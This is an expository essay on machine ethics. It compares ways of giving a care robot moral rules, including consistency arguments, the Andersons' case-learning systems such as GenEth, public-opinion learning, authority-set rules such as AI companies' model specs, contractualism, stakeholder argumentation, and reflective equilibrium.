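Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, who say they do not aim to defend Gewirth's theory, mention András Kornai's proposal to use it as a safeguard for advanced AI. A system that recognized both itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. But a system can contradict itself and still act, so its designers would also have to make it refuse actions that conflict with what it is committed to accepting.

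### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard and some other *constructivists* hold that certain rules are correct because anyone who acts at all has to accept them. On this view, a person who rejects such a rule fails a standard that is part of acting, much as a house that lets in rain fails a standard that is part of being a house.

David Enoch objected to this strategy in his 2006 article *Agency, Shmagency*. He imagines a "shmagent," who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If a constructivist tells the shmagent that what she does isn't really action, she can agree and ask why she should perform actions instead of shmactions. An account of what agency involves doesn't answer her, because she needs a reason to be an agent, just as someone building a shed needs a reason to build a house instead.

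Constructivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency. People can give up building houses, but giving something up is itself an action, and so is asking for a reason. Luca Ferrero has developed this reply in detail. If the shmagent really wants a reason, she is already reasoning about what to do, so the standards of that activity bind her. Otherwise, she hasn't asked a question that calls for an answer.

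Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose captors make him play chess forever can still ask why he should try to win. The constructivist can say that the prisoner can judge chess by his other concerns, whereas nobody can judge agency from outside it.

This reply works, but only for the kind of agency that asking for a reason requires. To ask for a reason, someone has to have purposes and weigh considerations for and against them. Clippy, the imaginary agent that ranks outcomes by their number of paperclips, could do that without respecting anyone's freedom. A richer idea of agency that included respect for others would yield more rules, but Clippy would not need to be that kind of agent. Constructivists therefore have to show that the richer kind of agency follows from the simpler kind, which brings back the disputed step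 in Gewirth's argument.

Even if they succeed, the result may not apply to the care robot, because Hooker and Kim do not regard machines as full agents. For them, the agent is the human programmer, who must choose rules that a person can ethically put into a machine.

### Consistency as a limit on rule sets

The philosopher Harry Gensler claims less for consistency. *Formal Ethics* (1996) has four main axioms, which in everyday language are roughly "Practice what you preach," "Make similar evaluations about similar cases," "Be consistent" and "To achieve an end, take the necessary means." Gensler presents them as principles that people with very different ethical theories can share, not as a complete theory.

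Gensler writes the axioms as bans on combinations rather than as "if … then" statements. An "if … then" version of the axiom about means would produce terrible advice, such as "If you want to kill your neighbor and need poison to do it, get poison." His version forbids only the combination of wanting to kill the neighbor, believing that poison is necessary, and not getting any, so a person can comply by giving up the murder.

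To judge whether cases are similar, Gensler compares actions by their *universal* properties, those that can be described without evaluative words, proper names or words such as "I." This rules out special treatment for John Doe by name, although someone could still pick him out by his exact height, birthday and fingerprints. "Done by a black person" also counts as a universal property, and Gensler's system can't exclude it because the system doesn't define which properties are morally relevant.

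Suppose an engineer approves of hiding a drug in one patient's food but condemns it for another patient whose case is exactly similar. Gensler's axioms require her to change one of these judgments, but they allow her either to condemn both deceptions or to approve of both. An engineer who programs the robot to deceive must also approve of robots deceiving her in the same circumstances. If she sincerely does, her position is consistent.

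## Rules learned from judged cases

An engineer who can't derive the care robot's rules from consistency alone could start from particular cases. People who disagree about whether preventing harm matters more than consent may still agree that a robot should tell a nurse when a patient skips a dose she needs to stay alive. If they judge enough cases, a program can search for a rule that reproduces their verdicts, and the robot can apply that rule to cases they haven't judged.

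Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built three systems around this idea, called MedEthEx, EthEl and GenEth.

### Duties that other duties can outweigh

The systems borrow their moral theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, none of which always prevails. A *prima facie duty* is one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, give Ross's list:

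- Fidelity: keep your promises and agreements.
- Reparation: make up for wrongs you have done.
- Gratitude: return favors.
- Justice: treat people as they deserve.
- Beneficence: do as much good as you can.
- Nonmaleficence: do as little harm as you can.
- Self-improvement: develop your own talents.

Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty prevails in a conflict and relied on people's intuitions about the case. Anderson and colleagues worry that this lets people rationalize whatever they feel like doing by claiming that the duty that supports it is the strongest. They want an explicit principle for resolving conflicts, learned from cases on which ethicists agree. The care robot could use such a principle in place of a priority ordering, and the duty that prevails could then depend on how much harm or benefit is at stake.

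### Scoring the options

MedEthEx advises health workers whose competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

Each option gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. In one training case, a patient with a life-threatening infection refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Accepting his refusal scores −2 for nonmaleficence, because it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. It scores +2 for autonomy, because she considers his decision fully autonomous. The verdict is that she should accept his refusal.

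This kind of dilemma has 18 possible cases on MedEthEx's scales. The program learned a principle from four of them that also covered the other 14. The principle is to try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or severely violate beneficence. The correct answers came from the work of two biomedical ethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist. The result therefore shows that four cases were enough to recover these ethicists' view, but not that other ethicists share it.

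Assigning the scores already takes moral judgment. To count as fully autonomous, a decision must be free of "irrational fears or values that will likely change over time." A worker who considered the patient's religious beliefs an irrational fear would give accepting the patient's decision only +1 for autonomy, and the principle would then require her to try again.

### From verdicts to clauses

The Andersons' systems learn principles by *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a tool for modeling and learning legal decisions, quotes the logician W. S. Jevons, who called induction "the inverse operation of deduction." Given the facts and verdicts of judged cases, the method looks for a rule from which each verdict can be deduced using the facts of its case.

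*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) works through an example about a car that can take control from its driver. In each case, an ethicist decides whether the car should do so, and both options get scores for five duties. The table shows the better option's score minus the other's for each duty.

| Case | Better option | Avoid collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy | Keep to speed limit | Prevent harm to people |
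|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave her in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of her lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to a hospital | Leave her in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
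| 5. Driver speeds heavily without an excuse | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver fails to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

A clause sets a minimum for some of these differences. One option counts as preferable to another if the differences between them meet every minimum in at least one clause. GenEth looks for clauses that accept all the ethicist's verdicts and reject all the reversed verdicts, which have the same numbers with opposite signs. For the first two cases, the search goes as follows:

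1. GenEth starts with minimums so low that every verdict passes, including the reversed ones.
2. For case 1, it raises the minimum for autonomy to −1. The ethicist's verdict has a difference of 2, so it passes. The reversed verdict has −2, so it fails.
3. Case 2 doesn't fit this clause, because taking control is better there even though the difference for autonomy is −2.
4. GenEth therefore tightens the first clause and adds a second one.

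The resulting principle prefers an option if either of these clauses holds:

- The difference for staying in lane is at least −1, and the difference for autonomy is at least −1.
- The difference for staying in lane is at least 1.

This principle also applies to case 3. Leaving the driver in control has differences of 0 for staying in lane and 2 for autonomy, so it satisfies the first clause. Taking control has differences of 0 and −2, so it satisfies neither clause. So the car should leave her in control, and the ethicist agrees.

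But the hospital didn't affect that result. The principle doesn't mention speed or harm, so it would also leave the reckless driver in case 5 alone. It gets case 4 wrong too, so GenEth adds a clause about collisions and a weak condition about harm. The new principle fits the first four cases, but in case 6 it would leave the driver in control as she approaches the person ahead.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, give the principle that GenEth learns from all six cases. It prefers an option if at least one of these conditions holds:

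- The difference for staying in lane is at least 1.
- The difference for avoiding collisions is at least 1.
- The difference for preventing harm is at least 1.
- The difference for keeping to the speed limit is at least 1, and the difference for preventing harm is at least −1.
- The differences for staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm are all at least −1.

They acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system might have to do, and they expect more cases to refine the principle.

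### When two verdicts conflict

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties, whereas GenEth builds its list by questioning an ethicist. *GENETH*, an earlier paper on the system by Anderson and Anderson, shows this with four cases in which a machine must decide whether to notify an overseer, such as a doctor, when a patient doesn't take her medicine.

1. The patient will suffer harm without the dose. The machine should notify.
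2. The dose would make her slightly more comfortable, and she doesn't want it. The machine should not notify.
3. The dose would make debilitating symptoms disappear, and she doesn't want it. The machine should notify.
4. The dose would make her slightly more comfortable, and she doesn't respond to the reminder at all. The machine should notify.

At first, cases 2 and 3 have identical scores but opposite verdicts, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the scale for benefit from ±1 to ±2. Case 4 then conflicts with case 2, and the ethicist adds a duty to maximize interaction with the patient.

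GenEth is useful for discovering distinctions that people make without stating them. It also applies the familiar principle of judging similar cases alike. However, an ethicist can resolve a contradiction by either changing a verdict or adding a distinction, and GenEth provides no test of which distinctions should count. For example, an ethicist who took men's refusals of treatment more seriously than women's could add the patient's sex as a feature and keep every verdict.

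### Putting the principles to work

EthEl, an eldercare system, uses a learned principle to decide when to remind a patient to take her medicine and when to notify an overseer. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours each effect would take. The scores for harm and benefit change over time, so a delay that is acceptable at nine may justify notifying the overseer by noon. The Andersons ran a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

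Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test" to check GenEth's principles. Five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the system's. A majority of the ethicists agreed with the system on every question.

The test was easier than that figure suggests. About 60% of the questions came from the cases GenEth had trained on. One of the five ethicists was a member of the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx addressed. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medical ethics partly because they thought its specialists agreed with each other more than those in other fields.

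These systems date from 2005 to 2015, but researchers still infer rules from cases, including in law. *Legal Rule Induction* (2025) tests how well AI models can infer legal rules from similar court decisions. The researchers used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether each inferred rule was logically equivalent to a known correct one, and reviewed its judgments on 114 rules by hand. Such a test requires a list of correct rules, which in ethics is what the learner is supposed to provide.

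### Asking the public

Members of the public could judge the cases instead of ethicists. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) propose that experts choose the relevant features, members of the public judge the dilemmas, and inductive logic programming extracts a principle from the majority's verdicts. Awad and coauthors, who include both Andersons, would consult citizens to break ties when policy experts can't agree.

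Their demonstration uses 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 responses. The sample was not representative, because visitors to the site are mostly college-educated men in their 20s and 30s. Awad and colleagues recommend using a nationally representative sample for real policy.

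In all 16 dilemmas, one group is crossing the road legally and the other illegally, and the majority always spared the legal group. The program learned a principle with two clauses, which both limit how much worse an option may be at sparing law-abiding people and at sparing the young. One clause also has a condition about women, and the other has one about men.

Awad and colleagues want a readable policy as well as a rule for the machine, so they also try an algorithm called Find-S. It starts with the narrowest possible clause and loosens it until it accepts every verdict. They demonstrate it on invented verdicts. The resulting clause accepts both the first verdict and its reverse, so it gives no guidance about that dilemma, although they state that it excludes every reversed verdict.

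### Two principles that fit the same cases

All 16 Moral Machine verdicts fit the learned principle, but they also fit a much simpler one: prefer an option if its score for sparing law-abiding people is at least 1 higher. The simpler principle doesn't mention age or sex.

The two principles lead to different verdicts in other cases. Suppose a car must hit either a man crossing legally or a boy crossing illegally. Sparing the man rather than the boy scores 2 higher for the law and 2 lower for the young.

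| Option | Difference for the law | Difference for the young | Simple principle (law at least 1) | Learned principle (law at least −2, young at least −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the man | 2 | −2 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Spare the boy | −2 | 2 | Rejects | Accepts |

(The learned principle's extra conditions about women and men don't affect this result.) Each of the 16 dilemmas involved either only adults or only children, so the respondents never had to choose between a child and an adult, and we can't tell from their verdicts which principle they would accept.

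The driving cases have the same problem. Giving the five duties fixed weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table, and adding up the weighted scores reproduces all six verdicts about the car. Anderson and colleagues may still be right that this method can't capture all the relations between duties in general.

Suppose a driver steers out of her lane to avoid hitting a child, and the car could steer her back. On the same scales, taking control has a difference of 2 for staying in lane, −2 for autonomy and −2 for preventing harm. The weighted total is 4 − 2 − 4 = −2, so the car should leave her in control. But GenEth's principle permits both options, because taking control is better for staying in lane and leaving her in control is better for preventing harm. When options tie, Anderson and Anderson allow the system to choose either.

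More judged cases would narrow the range of principles that fit. If an ethicist judged the case of the child, GenEth would have to revise its principle. But as with the hundred cases of consent, rival principles would still fit, so the learner needs another way to choose among them. GenEth favors general clauses because they cover more new cases, while Find-S favors narrow ones. Neither preference depends on which principle is morally better, so Anderson and Anderson describe GenEth's verdicts on untested cases as provisional.

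### What the verdicts contribute

Learning a rule from judged cases doesn't violate Hume's law, because "Notifying the doctor is preferable in this case" is already a normative claim. But the engineer has only a descriptive record that certain people judged notifying to be preferable. Awad and colleagues explicitly define "preferable" as preferable in the opinion of the experts or the public.

By itself, a principle learned from judged cases only summarizes what some people think. An engineer who wants to know what a robot ought to do also needs a bridge premise, such as "If ethicists agree that an option is preferable in a case like this, then it is preferable."

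GenEth can't supply the premise that the verdicts it learns from are correct, because it would learn just as readily from bad ones. When an ethicist tells GenEth that the better option avoids harm, it infers a duty to minimize harm. If the ethicist gave the opposite verdict, it would infer a duty to maximize harm and prompt the ethicist to confirm it.

An example in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) also shows how much the learned rules depend on the verdicts. A trainer teaches a customer-service chatbot by marking its answers as ethical or unethical. The first answer promises weight loss without evidence, and the trainer marks it as unethical. From this single case, the program infers that every answer is unethical, and it revises that rule when the trainer approves an answer supported by evidence. Later, the trainer approves an answer that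 exploits the customer's emotions without spreading a false belief. After four examples, the learned rules forbid making unsupported claims and spreading false beliefs but not exploiting emotions, even though the paper describes manipulating customers through fear or sadness as unethical.

One argument for the bridge premise comes from Ross, who thought ethics should start from what thoughtful, educated people are convinced of, much as science starts from observation. The Andersons similarly believe that people gain expertise by thinking long and deeply about ethics. If they are correct, agreement among ethicists is evidence about what is right, but it is unclear what could check that agreement the way a biopsy checks radiologists' agreement about a tumor.

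Awad and colleagues argue for using public opinion as a tie-breaker because consulting citizens produces a decision, promotes democratic values and makes people more willing to accept the technology. They don't claim that the majority is usually right about whom a car should spare. Their reasons for a government to adopt a rule could hold even if the rule were mistaken.

### The objection from intuition

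Hooker and Kim, who derive their own principles from the consistency of an agent's reasons, object that the Andersons' method rests on moral intuition. They say that an intuition isn't an argument, and that experiments suggest morally irrelevant details can change people's intuitions. They also point out that one reason to build autonomous vehicles is to remove human error, so it would be odd to train them on unreliable human judgments.

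The Andersons could answer that they use ethicists' intuitions instead of ordinary people's. Hooker and Kim reply that ethicists do no better, but their evidence is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite covers whether ethicists act on their moral beliefs, not whether ethicists' intuitions are reliable.

Hooker and Kim also object to the scores. Suppose a company could raise its share price by sending a manager to prison with false testimony. If 10,000 stockholders each gained one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh the total. With one stockholder, −2 would be enough, although the wrong done to her is the same. This would be a serious problem for a system that added up scores, but GenEth's clauses don't, so a clause could set a minimum for autonomy that no amount of benefit overrides. Whether GenEth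 learned such a clause would depend on the cases it received.

Anderson and Anderson's main defense is that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They expect agreement in many of the areas where autonomous systems will work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat one another. Where ethicists disagree, GenEth can help show whether they differ over which features matter, how strongly each is present, or how much weight it has.

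Restricting the machine to cases on which ethicists agree answers much of the worry about unreliable intuitions, since a verdict that many ethicists share is less likely to come from one person's mood or the wording of a question. But the restriction is hard to apply to a learned principle, because ethicists agreed about the training cases and the machine then applies the principle to cases they have never discussed. The engineer would have to know whether ethicists would agree about those too.

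Hooker and Kim add that a machine may be unable to avoid a decision, because not choosing is itself a choice. An adviser such as MedEthEx can leave a hard case to the health worker who consulted it, but a self-driving car about to hit someone has no time to consult anyone. The care robot has time, but if ethicists disagree about whether it should call a nurse against the patient's wishes, it can't leave the question to a nurse without calling one.

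## Rules set by authority, agreement or coherence

Ethicists may never agree about whether the care robot should call a nurse against its patient's wishes, but the hospital still needs a policy. Its ethics committee could issue one, the people concerned could agree on one, or someone could look for the policy that fits best with everything else she believes about patient care.

### Rules from an authority

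Machines often get their rules from somebody in a position to set them, such as a designer, a profession or a legislature. In Nallur, Dennis and colleagues' *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu start their engineering method by having people pick an ethical theory and a code that falls under it, such as the Nuremberg Code or the US laws of war. One available theory is divine-command ethics, which holds that God's commands determine what is right. Bringsjord personally prefers this theory, according to a footnote.

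Once an authority has issued a rule, logic can apply it:

1. The robot ought to follow the rules that the ethics committee issues.
2. The committee has issued the rule "Call a nurse if a patient refuses a dose she needs to stay alive."
3. This patient has refused a dose she needs to stay alive.
4. So the robot ought to call a nurse.

A program can also check whether the new rule conflicts with the committee's other rules and look for situations that none of them covers. Lines 2 and 3 are facts. Line 1 is the bridge premise, and it concerns who may decide.

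An ethics committee can have the last word on the robot's rules and still choose a bad one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart makes a similar point about courts in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he compares a court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, so the players have to accept it, but the scorer can still make a mistake because the game has a rule about what counts as a score. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer announces, the scorer could never be wrong, and the players would be playing a different game.

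### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can similarly ask whether the rule "Never delay pain medication to save money" is correct because the committee issued it, or whether the committee issued it because it is correct.

If the rule is correct because the committee issued it, then "Delay pain medication whenever that saves money" would have been correct if the committee had issued that instead. The committee would also have had no moral reason to choose one rule over the other, since neither was correct until it decided. If the committee issued the rule because the rule is correct, then something else makes it correct, such as the suffering it prevents, and the committee's decision is at most evidence that the rule is good.

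Some rules become right because somebody issues them. It may not matter whether the robot brings the evening doses at eight or at nine, as long as the nurses and the kitchen work to the same timetable. Neither time is correct until the hospital picks one. If it picks eight, a robot that arrives at nine causes trouble. But the decision has this effect only because there was already a reason to coordinate.

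Joseph Raz gives a more general defense of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argues that the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following her directives than by relying on your own judgment. If a nurse makes fewer errors by following the pharmacist's dose limits than by working out each dose herself, she has good reason to follow them, even when one looks wrong to her. This explains why she should obey without implying that the pharmacist's word makes a dose safe. The pharmacist's authority doesn't extend to whether to respect a patient's refusal, because knowing about doses gives no special insight into that question.

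Defenders of elected legislatures often argue instead that people who disagree may still need a common rule, and that giving everyone an equal vote treats them as equals, so the losing side has a reason to comply with a law it considers mistaken. This plausibly explains why a hospital should obey the law, but it doesn't settle whether the law is good. The argument also relies on a moral claim about equality, which a legislature can't make true by passing a law.

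AI companies are a current example of an authority that gives reasons for its rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for Claude itself and used in its training, describes the character and behavior the company wants the model to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasizes that the company explains its intentions "and the reasons behind them". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, restructures the equivalent document around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support human agency, and act with care. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI considers these values already present in earlier versions and wanted the new structure to explain why the model should act as it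 does. So Anthropic explains its rules largely through the character it hopes Claude will have, while OpenAI starts from understanding what people want. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

Anthropic calls its constitution "the final authority on our vision for Claude". That settles what Anthropic wants, but not whether Anthropic is right to want it. Giving reasons helps readers judge the second question, because they can accept that a company may decide how to train its own model and still argue that one of its reasons is bad.

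However, the reasons may not settle hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers. If honesty, care and harm minimization all lead to the same reply, readers can't learn from the example which of them takes priority when they conflict.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

A *contractualist* asks whether people could object to a rule, not who issued it. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an action is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. The test doesn't require an actual agreement. It compares the objections that different people would have to a principle with those they would have to the alternatives.

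Scanlon's best-known example is about Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match that many people are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him immediately, however large the audience. Each viewer's objection to missing part of the match is much weaker than Jones's objection to being left there, and the viewers can't add their objections together.

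The same reasoning supports the hospital's rule about pain medication. A patient in agony has a strong objection to waiting so the hospital can save money, while each taxpayer might object only to paying a few cents more. Contractualism therefore favors this rule over its opposite, which consistency alone could not do.

If people supply the candidate rules and rank the objections to each, a program can find the rule whose strongest objection is weakest. But suppose the hospital is choosing between these two rules:

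- The robot never calls a nurse against a patient's wishes. A confused patient could die because nobody checked her refusal.
- The robot always calls a nurse when a patient refuses a dose she needs. A lucid patient loses some control over her own care.

Someone has to tell the program which objection is stronger. A third rule that treats lucid and confused patients differently might give everyone less to complain about, but someone would have to think of it and judge the objections to it.

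Critics suspect that the word "reasonably" already contains the moral judgment that contractualism is supposed to explain. If an objection is reasonable only when the rule is wrong, the theory is circular. Scanlon replies that people can object on grounds such as pain, loss of control or being singled out arbitrarily, without first deciding that the rule is wrong. This answers the charge, at least for objections about pain, but it doesn't settle how to compare pain with loss of control. Two people who compare them differently may each find the other's objection unreasonable.

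The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to John Rawls on different grounds, pointing out that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. A patient isn't bound by a promise she would have made but didn't. Scanlon can accept this because he uses the imagined agreement to identify which reasons matter, not to bind anyone as a promise would. The reasons themselves have to justify the rule.

### Asking the stakeholders

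A hospital could also ask the people involved what they want. In the paper with Bringsjord and others, Vivek Nallur gives his own view and discusses a telepresence robot, which lets relatives or caregivers see and talk to an elderly person remotely. A caregiver may need to check on the patient while she is in her bedroom and expects privacy. Nallur proposes that when ethical principles conflict, the robot should follow the one its immediate stakeholders prefer for that kind of situation. This makes the robot's behavior more predictable, but it doesn't help when the patient and caregiver prefer different principles.

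Jiminy, named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience, is designed for that situation. Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre introduced it in *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2019) and developed it further with Pere Pardo in *The Jiminy Advisor* (2023). Each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the users or the legal system, has its own rule set. The program builds arguments from these rules and works out which arguments *attack* others, for example by denying their conclusions or one of their premises.

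A program can decide which arguments to accept in several ways. A cautious way is to accept every argument that nothing attacks and reject whatever those arguments attack. The program then accepts any argument whose attackers it has rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

Suppose the patient's rules support the argument "She has refused, so do not call a nurse," while the hospital's rules support "She needs the dose, so call a nurse." These attack each other, so the cautious method accepts neither. Jiminy has three ways to resolve such a conflict:

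- *Compare the arguments of all the stakeholders.* The law might have a rule that a dose doesn't count as needed once a doctor has canceled it. If a doctor has canceled this one, that defeats the hospital's argument and leaves the patient's standing.
- *Combine rules from different stakeholders.* The hospital might classify patients with a very high fever as lacking the capacity to decide, and the law might treat refusals without capacity as not binding. Together, these rules defeat the patient's argument if she has such a fever, though neither rule could do so alone.
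- *Use a priority among stakeholders that depends on the context.* For example, the hospital might prevail in an emergency and the patient at other times. Jiminy resorts to this only if the other methods fail.

Jiminy uses logic for much more than applying a finished rule. It can find a resolution that no stakeholder had noticed and show the patient which argument defeated hers. But she has agreed to the result only in the weak sense that she supplied some of the rules, and she may strongly object to what the program derived from everyone's rules together.

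The designer also had to decide whose rules to include. If the hospital's insurer were added, with a rule against calling nurses at night except in an emergency, its argument would attack the hospital's, and the robot might leave the patient alone. The night nurse and other patients who would have to wait while she answered the call might also want a say.

A natural answer, that everyone affected should take part, is a moral principle and is hard to apply. How a public hospital uses its nurses slightly affects nearly every taxpayer. It greatly affects a patient with advanced dementia, who may be unable to state any rules. If participants choose who takes part, someone still has to choose the first participants.

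A defender of Jiminy can reply that every procedure needs a starting point, and that including the patient, the hospital and the law is fairer than letting an engineer decide alone. People left out can complain, and the hospital can add them. This is a good argument for using something like Jiminy. But it depends on the value of fairness, which the program does not supply, since it would run just as well with only the manufacturer's rules.

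### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls describes a method that one person can use alone. She starts with her *considered judgments*, those she makes calmly, with the relevant information and without a personal stake in the answer. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either, whereas a program that learns principles from fixed verdicts cannot revise the verdicts. She continues until her principles and judgments fit together, a state Rawls calls *reflective equilibrium*.

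The description leaves a lot open, such as when to give up a judgment and when to give up a principle. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun fill in these details in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their model has a list of sentences and a record of which sentences imply which others. An agent has a set of commitments, which can include both verdicts and principles, and a theory, which is a set of principles meant to systematize them. The model scores three things:

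- *Account* (A) measures how well the theory's implications match the agent's current commitments.
- *Systematicity* (S) measures how much the theory implies relative to the number of principles it uses.
- *Faithfulness* (F) measures how well the current commitments preserve the ones she started with.

Each score has a maximum of 1, and with the weights that Beisbart and coauthors use as their standard setting, the total is:

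Z = 0.35 × A + 0.55 × S + 0.10 × F

To calculate A, the model adds a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication she hasn't yet accepted. It divides the sum by the number of sentences on the list, squares the result and subtracts that square from 1. It calculates F similarly, with a penalty of 1 for each initial commitment that she has dropped or reversed. A theory with a single principle always has an S of 1.

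The adjustment then goes as follows:

1. Keep the commitments fixed and choose the theory with the best combination of account and systematicity.
2. Keep that theory fixed and choose the commitments with the best combination of account and faithfulness.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.

Neither step can lower Z, because the score it leaves out stays the same. With a finite list of sentences, the process therefore ends, though not necessarily at the highest possible Z.

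### Two equilibria for one robot

An example about the care robot needs only seven sentences, with a pattern of implications that Beisbart, Betz and Brun use in their own illustrations. Two of the sentences are principles:

- P1: Follow a competent patient's wishes about her care.
- P2: Do whatever best protects the patient's health.

The other five are verdicts about what the robot should do for a competent patient.

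| Verdict | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep her diagnosis from her family if she asks | Implies it | Silent |
| Accept her refusal of a dose she needs | Implies it | Contradicts it |
| Bring her a dose that she needs and wants | Implies it | Implies it |
| Call a nurse against her wishes if she is in danger | Contradicts it | Implies it |
| Disinfect its gripper | Silent | Implies it |

Since P1 and P2 disagree about refusals, each also implies that the other is false.

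Suppose Priya starts with P2 and the first three verdicts. Her commitments are inconsistent, because P2 rules out accepting the refusal. As a theory, P1 contradicts her commitment to P2, which adds a penalty of 1. It also has two implications that she hasn't accepted, P1 itself and the verdict against calling a nurse, which add another 0.6. That gives A = 1 − (1.6/7)², or about 0.95. The same calculation for P2 gives about 0.83. Both have an S of 1, and no other theory does better, so she adopts P1.

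She now decides whether to keep P2 as a commitment. Keeping it would preserve her starting point but leave her with a commitment that her theory contradicts. The weighted total of A and F is 0.443 if she keeps P2 and 0.448 if she rejects it, so she rejects it. She also accepts that the robot shouldn't call a nurse even if the patient is in danger, and nothing changes after that.

The outcome depends on where someone starts.

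| Initial commitments | Final principle | Call the nurse? | Final Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis, refusal and wanted-dose verdicts | P1 | No | 1.000 |
| The wanted-dose, nurse and gripper verdicts | P2 | Yes | 1.000 |
| P2 and the diagnosis, refusal and wanted-dose verdicts (Priya) | P1 | No | 0.998 |
| All five verdicts | P1 or P2, at random | No or yes | 0.992 |

In the last row, two theories tie for the best score, and the model selects one at random. If the agent ends with P1, she also loses her commitment to disinfecting the gripper, because P1 doesn't imply it and adding another principle would make the theory less systematic. Most people would accept a slightly less systematic theory to keep that commitment. Changing the weights could produce that result, but someone has to choose them.

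Beisbart and coauthors use computer simulations to show that reflective equilibrium is definite enough to carry out. In their examples, an agent can start with inconsistent commitments and end with consistent ones, and she can give up an initial principle along the way. This answers critics who think the method is too vague to count as one, or that it only organizes what people already believe. The simulations did not test whether the final principles were morally correct.

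### Weighing reasons in a graph

A related system adjusts only one side. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit combined formal argumentation with what they call structural metaethics, the study of structural features that most ethical theories share. They assume that whether an action is required, permissible or forbidden depends on the weights of the reasons for and against it. A utilitarian and a follower of W. D. Ross can both use this framework, because they can express their disagreement as a disagreement about which facts are reasons.

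In the main example, you promised your mother that you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. She stole a toy from another child earlier today but now regrets it, and your mother has released you from the promise. Your mother's release is an *undercutter*, which reduces the weight of a reason to zero, while your niece's regret is an *attenuator*, which reduces it only partly.

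| Reason | Bears on | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | For eating it | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | For eating it | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | For giving it to her | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | For giving it to her | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Against giving it to her | 3 | 1 |

Eating the cake totals 2, and giving it away totals 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you ought to give it to your niece. Without the release and the regret, the totals would be 4 for eating it and 2 for giving it away.

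Alcaraz and coauthors stipulate these weights. For real use, they propose using a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modeled on natural selection, to estimate the weights from cases with known verdicts. The algorithm starts with 10 lists of weights and scores each by how many training verdicts it reproduces. High-scoring lists are more likely to survive. The algorithm then combines parts of some lists and changes some weights at random. It repeats these steps for 100 generations.

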